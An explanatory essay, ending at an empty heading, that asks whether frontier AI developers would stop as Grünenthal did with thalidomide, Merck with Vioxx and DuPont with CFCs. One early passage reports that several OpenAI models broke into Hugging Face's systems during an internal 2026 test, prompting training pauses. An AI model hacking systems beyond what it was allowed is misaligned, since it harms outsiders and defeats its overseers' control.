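# When companies gave up profitable technologies because of safety evidence, and what this implies for frontier AI

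## What counts as giving up a profitable technology for safety

Companies sometimes stop making or developing something profitable after evidence appears that it is dangerous. In 1961 the German drug company Grünenthal took thalidomide, a sedative, off the market after doctors connected it with severe birth defects. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015), it was among the best-selling drugs in the world at the time. In 1988 the American chemical company DuPont announced that it would stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone and were once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Other companies, such as the cigarette makers, had evidence of harm and kept selling their products.

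People now ask whether the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could stop in the same way. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the largest developers, all called for limits on their own industry. It also reports that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models entirely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. A day later, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for an international agreement.

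How much weight to give a statement like Amodei's depends partly on whether companies have ever done such a thing. Dobie (2026), in *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, cites Einstein and Russell on nuclear weapons and Rachel Carson on pesticides, and remarks that the people who create a threat rarely ask anyone to stop them. Einstein, Russell and Carson had no product to lose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on more relevant cases, including the tobacco and energy industries. The most direct precedents are companies that had a product to sell and gave it up after seeing the safety evidence. There are fewer of these than the usual lists suggest.

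### Four conditions

Abandonment means ending the production, sale or development of a technology with no stated plan to resume. Most of the reasons for doing so are dull ones. An abandonment counts as giving up a profitable technology for safety if it meets four conditions:

1. There was a product, or a project with money behind it.
2. It earned money, or its backers expected it to.
3. The people who could have continued were the ones who stopped.
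4. Safety evidence was a decisive cause: without it the halt would not have happened, or would have come much later.

The first condition excludes ideas that nobody began to build. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems, between "non-development" (deciding not to build) and "abandonment" (ceasing to build or use). *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists the physicist Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb among cases of restraint. It may have been restraint, but it doesn't count here because nobody began to build the bomb and no company lost sales.

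Whether a technology counts as profitable depends on who would have received the money. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no firm could charge the world for it. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of three case studies by the research group AI Impacts, names this uncertainty about who could capture the value as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

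The third condition excludes several famous cases. If a legislature ends a company's project, the company hasn't given it up.

The fourth condition does not require altruistic motives. A company that stops because a damning study makes it fear liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, has still stopped because of the evidence. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* uses a different test, counting cases as resisted technological temptations only if the concern is about harms that will not soon fall on the decision-maker. That test suits a study of moral restraint, but cases where a company stopped out of self-interest are at least as informative for predicting what an AI company would do.

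Who suffers the harm still matters, because it affects whether evidence alone can reduce sales. A painkiller that causes heart attacks hurts the person who takes it, so once patients and doctors hear of the risk, many stop using or prescribing it. CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which harmed everyone and not just the households that bought refrigerators. Economists call this an external harm, one that falls on people other than the maker and the buyer, so the price does not reflect it. Even fully informed buyers may keep buying, and a halt then requires something more, such as a law, a lawsuit, a boycott or a substitute (another product that does the same job and that the same firm or its rivals can sell). Thalidomide is harder to classify because the mother took the pill but the child was injured. Few parents would regard that injury as somebody else's problem, so the effect on demand was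 the same as if the harm had fallen on the buyer.

Frontier AI can harm both its users and outsiders. A wrong medical answer hurts the user. In 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. That incident harmed an outsider and involved no customers who could have been scared away.

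### Withdrawal, phase-out, cancellation and moratorium

A withdrawal takes a product off the market after it has gone on sale. Withdrawals are fairly ordinary in medicine, where a large company has other drugs to sell. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* reports that companies eventually withdraw about 4% of new drugs because of serious harms that earlier trials had missed.

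In a phase-out, a company ends production in steps over years, usually while a substitute takes over. DuPont stopped making CFCs this way. The company keeps earning from the old product in the meantime and may also earn from the substitute.

A cancellation ends a project before it has produced anything for sale. The sacrifice is hard to measure because it consists of forecast profits and money already spent, which continuing the project would not recover. Motives are also hard to judge. Maas argues that when a state drops a technology because of its risks or its cost, later observers tend to conclude that the technology was never viable. Observers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and believe that a dead-end project was abandoned on principle.

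A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary, with conditions or a date for resuming, so it is not abandonment, though it can lead to it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) sets out the economics in a model where people learn about a technology both by building it and by waiting. In the model, building is risky because it is irreversible, and waiting delays benefits that people want soon. Holding back now keeps open the option of halting later if the danger proves too great. That option has value only if new evidence arrives during the wait and someone is prepared to act on it.

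So far, the AI companies' own halts have all been temporary. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Nolan, and Anthropic did so for several weeks, both after incidents with their models. Anthropic later delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted this delay.

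### The cases

| Technology | Who stopped | When | Who made the decision | Still stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide as a sedative | Grünenthal | 1961 | The company | Yes, but the drug is back for other diseases |
| Vioxx, a painkiller | Merck | 2004 | The company | Yes |
| CFCs in spray cans | S. C. Johnson, a maker of household goods | 1975 | The company | Yes; a US ban followed in 1978 |
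| CFC production | DuPont | Announced 1988 | The company, after governments had agreed a treaty | Yes |
| PFAS, long-lasting fluorine chemicals | 3M | Announced 2000 (some) and 2022 (all) | The company | Other firms still make them |
| Facial recognition, wholly or for police use | IBM, Amazon, Microsoft | 2020 | The companies | In part; rivals kept selling |
| The American supersonic airliner | Boeing and other contractors | 1971 | The US Congress | Yes; nobody revived the project |
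| Some recombinant DNA experiments (joining genes from different organisms) | Molecular biologists | 1974 | The scientists themselves | No; most resumed under safety rules |
| Some gain-of-function research (giving organisms new or stronger properties) | Researchers with US federal grants | 2014 | The US government | Funding resumed from 2017; a new suspension followed in 2025 |
| Leaded petrol for cars | Fuel companies | 1970s to 2021 | Mostly governments | Yes |
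| Cigarettes | Nobody | – | – | Never stopped |
| Training of some frontier AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2026 | The companies | No; the summer pauses lasted weeks |

Three of the usual examples plainly fail a condition. Congress cancelled the supersonic airliner, which Boeing would have kept building. Scientists chose to pause their own recombinant DNA research, but it was laboratory work with no product on sale, and they meant to resume it. A government funder imposed the gain-of-function pause on researchers, some of whom objected. These cases are poor evidence that a company will give up its own profits, though they are still worth studying as examples of public funding decisions and temporary halts.

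The last column needs some care because a substance can still be used or tested after a company decides to stop selling it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved thalidomide in 1998 as a treatment for a painful complication of leprosy, according to *Unrealized potential of drug repositioning in Europe during COVID-19 and beyond*. Grünenthal itself kept supplying the drug free to leprosy patients in India until 1984, according to *A history of thalidomide in India*. A different firm, Tremeau Pharmaceuticals, tried to bring back the compound in Vioxx by testing it on patients with haemophilia, but ended the trial in 2022 because too few people enrolled.

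### How to tell whether a cause was decisive

Companies usually give a reason when they give up a technology. Merck (2004) told pharmacists that it was withdrawing Vioxx because of new results from a three-year clinical trial. The stated reason is a starting point, but calling the evidence "decisive" means claiming that the company would not have stopped without it, which nobody can observe.

Asking whether a firm would have stopped without a given factor can also identify more than one decisive cause. A firm might quit only if it has both a study showing harm and a substitute for the product, in which case both are decisive. But the test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. If a regulator is about to ban a product just as customers are about to abandon it, either would have ended sales, so the test wrongly rules out each cause. In such cases, we should ask whether the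 firm would have stopped with neither.

The easiest check is the order of events. Safety evidence cannot have caused a halt that managers had already decided on before the evidence existed. A short gap between the evidence and the halt suggests a connection but doesn't show what the connection was. DW's *Thalidomide survivors still struggle 60 years on* (2021) gives the dates for Germany, where deformities in children had been increasing since 1959. A newspaper published the suspicion about thalidomide on 26 November 1961, and the drug left the market the next day. The timing suggests that the article prompted the withdrawal, but not whether the company feared for patients, its reputation or its finances, since the article gave it reason to worry about all three.

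Comparing firms or countries can help separate the effect of safety evidence from other causes. If two face the same evidence and only one gives up the technology, something besides the evidence made the difference. After Merck withdrew Vioxx, FDA advisers recommended that two similar painkillers from its rival Pfizer stay on sale with severe warnings. *Getting It Right*, an article on clinical trials, reports that the FDA later asked Pfizer to withdraw one of them. The comparison is imperfect because Merck had a long trial of its own drug and the evidence on the three products always differed somewhat. Nearly all comparisons between companies have a similar flaw.

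Internal documents are the most direct record of a company's decision, and they can change our estimate of when it had the safety evidence. Lawsuits revealed Merck analyses from April 2001 that found significantly higher mortality among patients on Vioxx in two Alzheimer's trials. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, Merck neither gave these analyses to the FDA nor published them in good time. Because such documents mostly surface through litigation, historians know much less about firms that quietly gave up a technology than about firms that were sued.

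The reasons insiders give for abandoning a technology can also differ from those reported publicly. Chappidi and Singh found that ethical concerns had contributed to 81 of 91 publicly documented cases of abandoned AI systems. In 12 cases they collected through an anonymous survey, practitioners mentioned technical difficulties most often, followed by shortages of money, time or skill. This difference does not prove that companies misrepresent their motives, because organisations had already deployed 85% of the systems in the public cases, while many of those in the survey were never deployed. But it is a good reason to be wary of a history that relies on press coverage.

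Vioxx would probably have stayed on sale for some time without the trial, and the evidence on this question is unusually good. CBS News reported in 2004, before the withdrawal, that the FDA planned no immediate action on the drug. PBS (2004) reported that Merck believed it could have kept selling Vioxx with the new data on the label, and Merck mentioned the availability of alternative treatments among its reasons for not doing so. Companies have a strong incentive to make an exit look voluntary, but the FDA's position supports Merck's claim.

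### A sacrifice that costs nothing

The most common mistake is to treat a failing product as a profitable one. For example, a hypothetical company makes an industrial solvent and is losing customers to a cheaper rival. Its materials and other running costs equal half of its sales. The plant costs another $30 million a year, which the company would save by closing it.

| Year | Sales ($m) | Running costs ($m) | Plant ($m) | Profit ($m) |
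|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 (forecast) | 45 | 22.5 | 30 | –7.5 |

At the end of year 3, a study links the solvent to liver damage. The company announces that it is giving up a $60 million business to protect the public. That figure is accurate but almost useless for judging what the company gave up, because the business would have lost $7.5 million in year 4. Suppose the company also sells a newer solvent, made in another plant with spare capacity, and expects a third of the remaining customers to switch to it. Those customers would bring in $15 million of sales, half of it profit. Closing the business would then leave the company $15 million better off in year 4 than keeping it open.

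A memo from the spring proposing to shut the plant would reveal this. So would a rival that had a profitable business in the same solvent, read the same study, and kept selling. The order of events would not reveal it, because the study did come first.

Probabilities make this more precise. If the chance of closure within two years was 90% without the study and 98% with it, the study added eight percentage points. Suppose instead that sales had held at $100 million, with $20 million of profit a year, and that the study raised the chance of closure from 5% to 60%. The study then added 55 points, and the company would give up substantial profits by closing. Both companies could issue the same press release. The chance of closure after the study shouldn't be counted as 100% just because the plant closed, since that would attribute to the study whatever luck and the market contributed.

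Vioxx shows that the suspicion can go too far. Its sales had slipped, which makes it look like the solvent in year 2, but it was still one of Merck's most important products when the company withdrew it. Sales fell 18% in the second quarter of 2004, to $653 million, according to CBS News. Four quarters at that level come to about $2.6 billion, slightly more than the drug brought in during all of 2003.

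## Evidence of harm to users: thalidomide and Vioxx

Thalidomide and Vioxx both injured their users, if we count a mother and her child as one user, so evidence of harm could by itself deter buyers. Thalidomide caused a limb defect that most doctors had never seen, so a handful of cases was enough to raise the alarm. But Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common anyway, and doctors could not tell which ones the drug had caused.

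### Thalidomide's first side effect

Grünenthal launched thalidomide in West Germany in November 1957 under the name Contergan and promoted it as a safe sedative. Other sedatives could kill in overdose, but even huge doses of thalidomide did not kill mice. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, the mice survived because the drug barely dissolves and they absorbed little of it, which Grünenthal's researchers would have found if they had measured its level in the blood. Nobody tested the drug on pregnant animals before people took it.

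West Germany had no rules for factory-made medicines in 1957, as the Social Democrat Elinor Hubert later reminded parliament (Bundestag, *44. Sitzung*, 1962). She said that daily consumption of thalidomide had run into the millions, and that some guesthouse owners left it on bedside tables like a sweet. The Sydney Morning Herald reported from the later trial that Grünenthal's sales department called the drug "the apple of our eye" because it was so profitable.

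The first reports of harm from thalidomide concerned nerve damage. From April 1959, pharmacists and doctors told Grünenthal's representatives about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. In October, a neurologist, R. Voss, wrote to the company about three patients who had developed nerve inflammation after a year on the drug. Grünenthal replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". Voss presented the cases at a congress the following April. Another neurologist, Frenkel, wrote a paper on 20 patients. Company representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it, and it was not published until May 1961. By the end of that month, doctors had linked at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage to long-term use, and Grünenthal took steps to make the drug available only on prescription.

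So Grünenthal kept selling thalidomide for two and a half years after the first warnings. World Socialist Web Site (2012), a partisan outlet, reports that sales fell sharply after the magazine *Der Spiegel* published doctors' doubts in August 1961, when more than a million people were taking the drug regularly. It gives no sales figures, but it seems likely that sales were no longer growing when the company stopped. Unlike the solvent maker's losses to a cheaper rival, though, this decline was a response to safety evidence.

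### A defect that doctors hardly ever saw

In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist, Weidenbach, described a child with phocomelia, a condition in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. Weidenbach could find no similar case in the German literature or in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children, which went back to 1913. In September 1960 two doctors, Kosenow and Pfeiffer, presented two more children with severe limb defects, born on consecutive days in the same small town. The paediatrician Wiedemann had seen four such cases in the 1950s and then saw 13 in ten months, a rate almost 40 times as high.

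Doctors therefore knew of the epidemic well before they knew its cause. Wiedemann ruled out infection and radiation, among other causes. The Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz asked one affected family about medicines and received a list of ten drugs without Contergan on it. Another paediatrician, Weicker, came very close to finding the cause in August 1961. Five of his 20 case histories mentioned Contergan, but he dropped the idea because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used the drug widely and had no such births.

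Lenz linked the birth defects to Contergan in November. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, a podcast transcript, describes visits to two families on consecutive days. The first mother mentioned that she had taken Contergan. The father in the second family already suspected the drug because he had read that the tablets damaged nerves. The reports of nerve damage had not stopped sales, but they helped expose the birth defects. Weicker then rechecked his files at Lenz's request and found 34 cases in which the mother had taken the drug.

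The Sydney obstetrician William McBride delivered babies with similar limb defects on 4 May, 24 May and 8 June 1961. He found that thalidomide was the only drug all three mothers had received, and by 13 June he had persuaded his hospital to stop using it. Three cases were strong evidence even without a comparison group, because such defects are very rare without the drug. The hospital had about 4,000 births a year, or roughly 380 in those five weeks. If such defects (phocomelia) normally affect one baby in 100,000, the expected number of cases was 0.0038, and the chance of three or more was about one in 100 million.

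A case series, a collection of patients with the same injury and no control group, can identify a cause when the injury is rare, looks distinctive and follows an exposure that the patients share. In a letter published in *The Lancet* on 16 December 1961, McBride reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, compared with about 1.5% of babies in general.

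Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, estimated that 0.17% of all newborns in Hamburg were affected. Other malformations had not become more common over the same period, as they probably would have if the increase had come from better record-keeping or from something generally harmful like radiation. They also found that thalidomide did its damage between the 27th and 40th day after conception.

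This narrow window explains why a good scientist could still doubt the connection. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, probably the leading expert on the causes of birth defects, pointed out that some women who took thalidomide while pregnant had healthy children, and that others had affected children but denied taking it. Many of the women with healthy children had taken it too late to do harm, and some of those who denied taking it had unknowingly taken it in a mixed preparation. Warkany later wrote that the real proof came when the epidemic disappeared after Grünenthal withdrew the drug.

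### Twelve days in November 1961

Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November and reached Heinrich Mückter, its chief scientist, who earned a share of every package sold. Lenz asked for thalidomide to be withdrawn immediately and repeated the request in writing the next day. That weekend he told a conference of paediatricians that he suspected a drug, without naming it.

Three Grünenthal representatives met Lenz on 20 and 21 November, with local health officials present at the first meeting. The representatives demanded his files, warned him of legal consequences if his accusations were false, and would not rule out suing him. They met again on 24 November at the regional health ministry in Düsseldorf, where Grünenthal agreed to warn women on the label not to take the drug during pregnancy but did not agree to withdraw it.

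Two days later the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* reported the suspicion. Within hours, Grünenthal announced that it would withdraw Contergan, and it did so on Monday 27 November. The company told the West German medical association that press reports had "undermined the basis of scientific discussion".

If officials had threatened a ban, Grünenthal gave up rather little by withdrawing thalidomide first. Scientific American's account comes close to describing such a threat. After Grünenthal's representatives had left the Düsseldorf meeting, the officials decided that a warning label was not enough and that the state's interior ministry would cable local health departments to stop sales. But the account does not report that anyone told the company. On 7 December, the federal health minister, Elisabeth Schwarzhaupt, told the Bundestag that the manufacturer had removed the drug on 27 November,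 and that the states would have to consider a ban if it returned to the market (*7. Sitzung*, 1961). Vargesson writes that thalidomide was "banned" in November 1961, which does not fit the minister's statement.

Most likely, the authorities issued no formal ban and perhaps made no explicit threat, but Grünenthal could foresee a ban. The authorities had the power to impose one, and the company's representatives had just spent an afternoon watching officials listen to Lenz.

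The simple test for a decisive cause doesn't work here, because the officials would probably have stopped sales within days, at least in one state, without the newspaper, and the newspaper would probably have been enough without the officials. Both depended on Lenz's evidence. That evidence alone, delivered privately to the people who earned money from the drug, had led to a warning label after nine days.

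The date when Grünenthal first had evidence of birth defects is also disputed. According to an Associated Press timeline (2012), a gynaecologist warned the company about deformities in 1959. *The History of Thalidomide* dates the first suspicion to 1961, but also records that the first affected child was born in December 1956, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had brought home samples. Vargesson treats what the company knew, and when, as an open question. If the 1959 date is right, the case looks much worse for the idea that companies act on evidence of harm.

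### Countries that stopped later, and one that never started

Distillers, which sold the drug in Britain and Australia, did not receive word of McBride's suspicions in London until 21 November, five months after his hospital had acted on them. It withdrew the drug within days of Grünenthal doing so. Sellers elsewhere were slower, although the news was public by then. The drug stayed on the market in Canada until March 1962, and Japan's recall came in September, ten months after Germany's. The evidence was the same everywhere, so the delay must have come from the sellers and the authorities. Because of it, women who became pregnant in those months took a drug that Germans already knew to avoid.

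The United States avoided most of the harm because the drug never went on general sale there. The American licensee, William S. Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer, kept objecting that the application was incomplete. She knew about the nerve damage. During the war, she had also studied how rabbits process the malaria drug quinine, and found that adult rabbits break it down easily but fetal rabbits cannot. So she asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide was safe throughout pregnancy.

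Merrell's evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy covered only late pregnancy, and it was poor. The obstetrician Ray Nulsen published a reassuring paper in June 1961, but later admitted under oath that Merrell's director of clinical research had written it. Nulsen had reported his results to the company by telephone, over lunch or while playing golf.

Kelsey did not know about the births in Europe and had no proof that thalidomide harmed a fetus. Unlike Lenz, however, she had to agree before the company could sell the drug, so missing evidence counted against it, whereas in Germany it had counted in the drug's favour. But Merrell could still legally hand out the drug for "trials" without approval, and it distributed millions of pills to doctors. One of Nulsen's patients took a single dose in about October 1961, and her daughter was born with shortened arms.

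Congress closed much of that gap in October 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. The new law required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, ended automatic approval after 60 days, and made researchers obtain patients' consent for most trials. West German politicians debated similar changes that month. Hubert doubted that even West Germany's first medicines act, passed in 1961, would have prevented the disaster, because it let companies sell new substances without prescription until someone had shown them to be harmful.

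### The trial, the money and the drug's return

The criminal trial of nine Grünenthal managers and employees opened near Aachen in 1968. According to Jungle World, they were charged with intentional bodily harm and negligent homicide, and the court ended the case in December 1970 on the grounds that their guilt was minor and the public had little interest in continuing. DW reports that the trial ended without a verdict, whereas *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021) describes the outcome as "not guilty". The court's reasons support DW's account, since a court would not call the defendants' guilt minor if it were acquitting them.

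Before the trial ended, Grünenthal agreed to pay 100 million marks into a foundation, and the government added 100 million more. In exchange, the victims lost the right to sue the company. The foundation had spent the money by 1997, and the German state has since paid most of the cost, around €1.8 billion by 2021. Liability therefore did little to bring about the withdrawal, unless managers foresaw it, and Grünenthal paid much less than the cost of the damage.

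The court did hold that companies must take a drug off the market when there is doubt about whether it causes birth defects, without waiting for final proof. The Grünenthal defendants had argued, almost seven years after the withdrawal, that there was still no proof.

Thalidomide came back into use. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, and doctors now also use it against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. American patients receive it under a programme called S.T.E.P.S., which registers doctors, pharmacies and patients and requires pregnancy tests and contraception. This is possible because doctors know that the danger lies in a few weeks of pregnancy. But in Brazil, patients with leprosy have shared their tablets with people who did not understand the risk, and Vargesson reports a new generation of affected children.

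### A suspected defect that was less distinctive

The next German controversy after thalidomide shows that whether evidence became strong enough for a drug company to act on depended heavily on the type of injury. Duogynon was a hormone preparation that the Berlin company Schering sold as a pregnancy test. In 1967 the British paediatrician Isabel Gal warned in *Nature* that it might cause spina bifida, a defect of the spine. Spina bifida was already fairly common, with a rate closer to one in a thousand births than one in a hundred thousand, so no doctor could conclude much from three cases.

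A large West German study followed 14,800 pregnant women and their children from 1964 to 1973, and its researchers noticed a correlation between Duogynon and birth defects. The statisticians explained away several such associations. For instance, women who took hormones or tranquillisers in early pregnancy had more miscarriages, but doctors often prescribed these drugs because a miscarriage already threatened. This objection is reasonable, though also convenient for a manufacturer. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn show that the study excluded women who kept taking prescription drugs during pregnancy, among others. These exclusions removed 59% of the pregnancies, many of which involved a hormone test.

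Sweden banned hormonal pregnancy tests in 1972 and Norway in 1973. Schering took its test, Duogynon, off the West German market only in 1981, after parents had campaigned and sued. By then, the court's principle that doubt should be enough was a decade old. People still dispute whether the drug caused harm.

A randomised trial can settle such a dispute by assigning the drug by chance. The two groups are then alike on average in every other respect, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the treatment. Nobody could ethically run such a trial on pregnant women to look for birth defects, but researchers could test a painkiller on adults this way, and a randomised trial led Merck to withdraw Vioxx.

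### Vioxx and the missing placebo

Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers can cause ulcers and bleeding because they block two related enzymes, one of which protects the lining of the stomach. Vioxx mainly blocked the other enzyme. To show that this made Vioxx safer for the stomach, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach problems, but 17 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with four on naproxen.

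The trial had no placebo group, so these numbers could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck argued for the second explanation, which had some basis because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood clot less easily. But if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than the quarter to a third that aspirin perhaps prevents.

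The published count also left out three Vioxx patients who had heart attacks. Including them made the count 20 against four. The authors replied that these heart attacks happened after a cut-off date they had set in advance. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern, saying that at least two of the authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication.

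In a 2004 *Lancet* paper, Jüni and colleagues pooled the randomised trials of Vioxx in the order in which they had appeared. By the end of 2000, the combined data already showed about 2.3 times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with the comparison treatments. They also found that naproxen had at most a small protective effect, and argued that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier. Pooling trials is easier in hindsight, and the confidence interval was wide (1.2 to 4.3). Still, if Merck had applied the Aachen court's standard, under which serious doubt is enough, VIGOR would have been a good reason to stop selling Vioxx, or at least to run a large trial with heart attacks as its main question. Merck did neither, though the FDA had it add the VIGOR findings to the label in April 2002.

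### The trial that ended the argument

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial testing Merck's hope that Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps, which can turn into cancer. This use would have given the company a new group of customers. The trial randomly assigned 2,586 people with a history of polyps to take 25 mg of Vioxx or a placebo daily for three years. An outside board monitored safety during the trial.

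| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patients with a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event | 46 | 26 |
| Patient-years of observation | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

Bresalier and colleagues published these figures in 2005, reporting a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). In absolute terms, this is about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would see about one extra case every three years, alongside heart attacks with other causes.

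The first version of the paper reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, which would have reassured people who took the drug briefly. The journal corrected this in 2006, after it emerged that the paper had misdescribed a statistical test. The main result did not change. Because the comparison was with a placebo, Merck could no longer attribute the difference in risk to naproxen.

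### How many people it takes to see the harm

A standard formula gives the number of people a trial needs in each group in order to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the drug and p₂ is the risk with it. In APPROVe, rates of 0.78 and 1.50 events per 100 patient-years come to risks of about 2.3% and 4.5% over three years. The numerator is then 0.0225 + 0.0430 = 0.0655, the denominator is 0.022² = 0.000484, and n is about 1,060. APPROVe had almost 1,300 patients in each group, so it was just large enough to detect a near-doubling of risk.

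The same formula shows what happens with other harms:

| Harm | Risk without drug | Risk with drug | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease, risk nearly doubled | 2.3% | 4.5% | 1,060 |
| Common disease, risk up by a fifth | 2.3% | 2.76% | 18,300 |
| Common disease, 0.17 points added | 2.3% | 2.47% | 126,000 |
| Very rare defect, 0.17 points added | 0.001% | 0.171% | 4,700 |

The last two rows add the same number of injuries per person. The 0.17 points are borrowed from the share of Hamburg newborns with the thalidomide defect. When the injury is one that almost never happens otherwise, a trial needs 4,700 people in each group, and in practice a few alert doctors can do without the trial. When it adds to a common disease, a trial needs about 27 times as many people, and alert doctors are no help. (The formula is only approximate when risks are this low, but the contrast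 is far too large for that to matter.)

A drug can therefore injure more people than thalidomide did without anyone noticing. In a 2005 *Lancet* paper, Graham, who worked at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate depends on assumptions about how long people took the drug and at what dose, and Merck disputed it. Even a tenth of the lower figure would be close to the number of children thalidomide is thought to have harmed worldwide.

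### What Merck gave up

Merck moved much faster on APPROVe than it had on VIGOR. In September 2004, the safety board recommended stopping the trial. Merck asked the FDA for a meeting on 27 September, told the agency of its decision the next day, and announced a worldwide withdrawal on 30 September. Vioxx had brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, about a ninth of the company's sales. Merck's shares fell by 27% on the day of the announcement, reducing the company's market value by roughly $27 billion.

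However, Merck's managers may have expected to win back some of the lost sales with Arcoxia, a newer drug of the same type. Merck was already selling Arcoxia in dozens of countries and hoped to sell it in the United States too, although the evidence against Vioxx was bound to raise questions about it. The FDA rejected Arcoxia in 2007.

Merck may also have expected that withdrawing Vioxx would limit the lawsuits, but in November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of about 27,000 claims, without admitting fault. Many of those claims concerned heart attacks that happened after the VIGOR trial, while Merck was still arguing that naproxen explained the difference in heart attack rates.

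## Evidence of a harm not yet measured: CFCs and DuPont's promise

Merck could compare patients on Vioxx with patients on a placebo, but nobody could run a similar trial for CFCs because there is only one ozone layer. When two chemists first described the danger of CFCs in 1974, their evidence was laboratory measurements and a calculation, and no instrument had yet detected a loss of ozone. People who bought refrigerators also had little reason of their own to stop, because the harm fell mainly on others. Much therefore depended on what evidence the makers of CFCs would accept. DuPont, the largest of them, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if the evidence was good enough, and almost 13 years later it announced that it would stop.

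### How CFCs destroy ozone

The stratosphere contains a layer of ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. This layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. CFCs made good refrigerants because they are almost inert, so they do not burn or poison anyone. For the same reason, they stay in the air. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere.

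Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, asked where the CFCs would end up, and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and sunlight near the ground lacks the short wavelengths that could break them apart. They drift slowly upwards instead. At 20 to 40 km, ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule. The chlorine then goes through two reactions, over and over:

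Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and forms chlorine monoxide (ClO). A loose oxygen atom (O) then pulls that oxygen away, leaving ordinary oxygen and a chlorine atom that can react with another ozone molecule. The chlorine is a catalyst, meaning it drives the reaction and comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Sometimes the chlorine takes hydrogen from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which does not react with ozone, but another reaction can release the chlorine. The destruction ends permanently only when the chlorine sinks to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it.

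Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, which then held about five years' worth of production. If production stayed constant, the amount would keep rising until losses matched production, at 40 to 150 years' worth, or very roughly 10 to 30 times as much as in 1974. Freezing production would therefore not have stopped the danger from growing, and even a complete stop would have worked slowly. Fifty years after the last release, between 29% (e^(–50/40)) and 72% (e^(–50/150)) of the gas would remain.

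Molina and Rowland pointed out that the calculation covered only reactions between gases, and that scientists knew almost nothing about what chlorine might do on the surface of particles in the stratosphere.

### "Reputable evidence"

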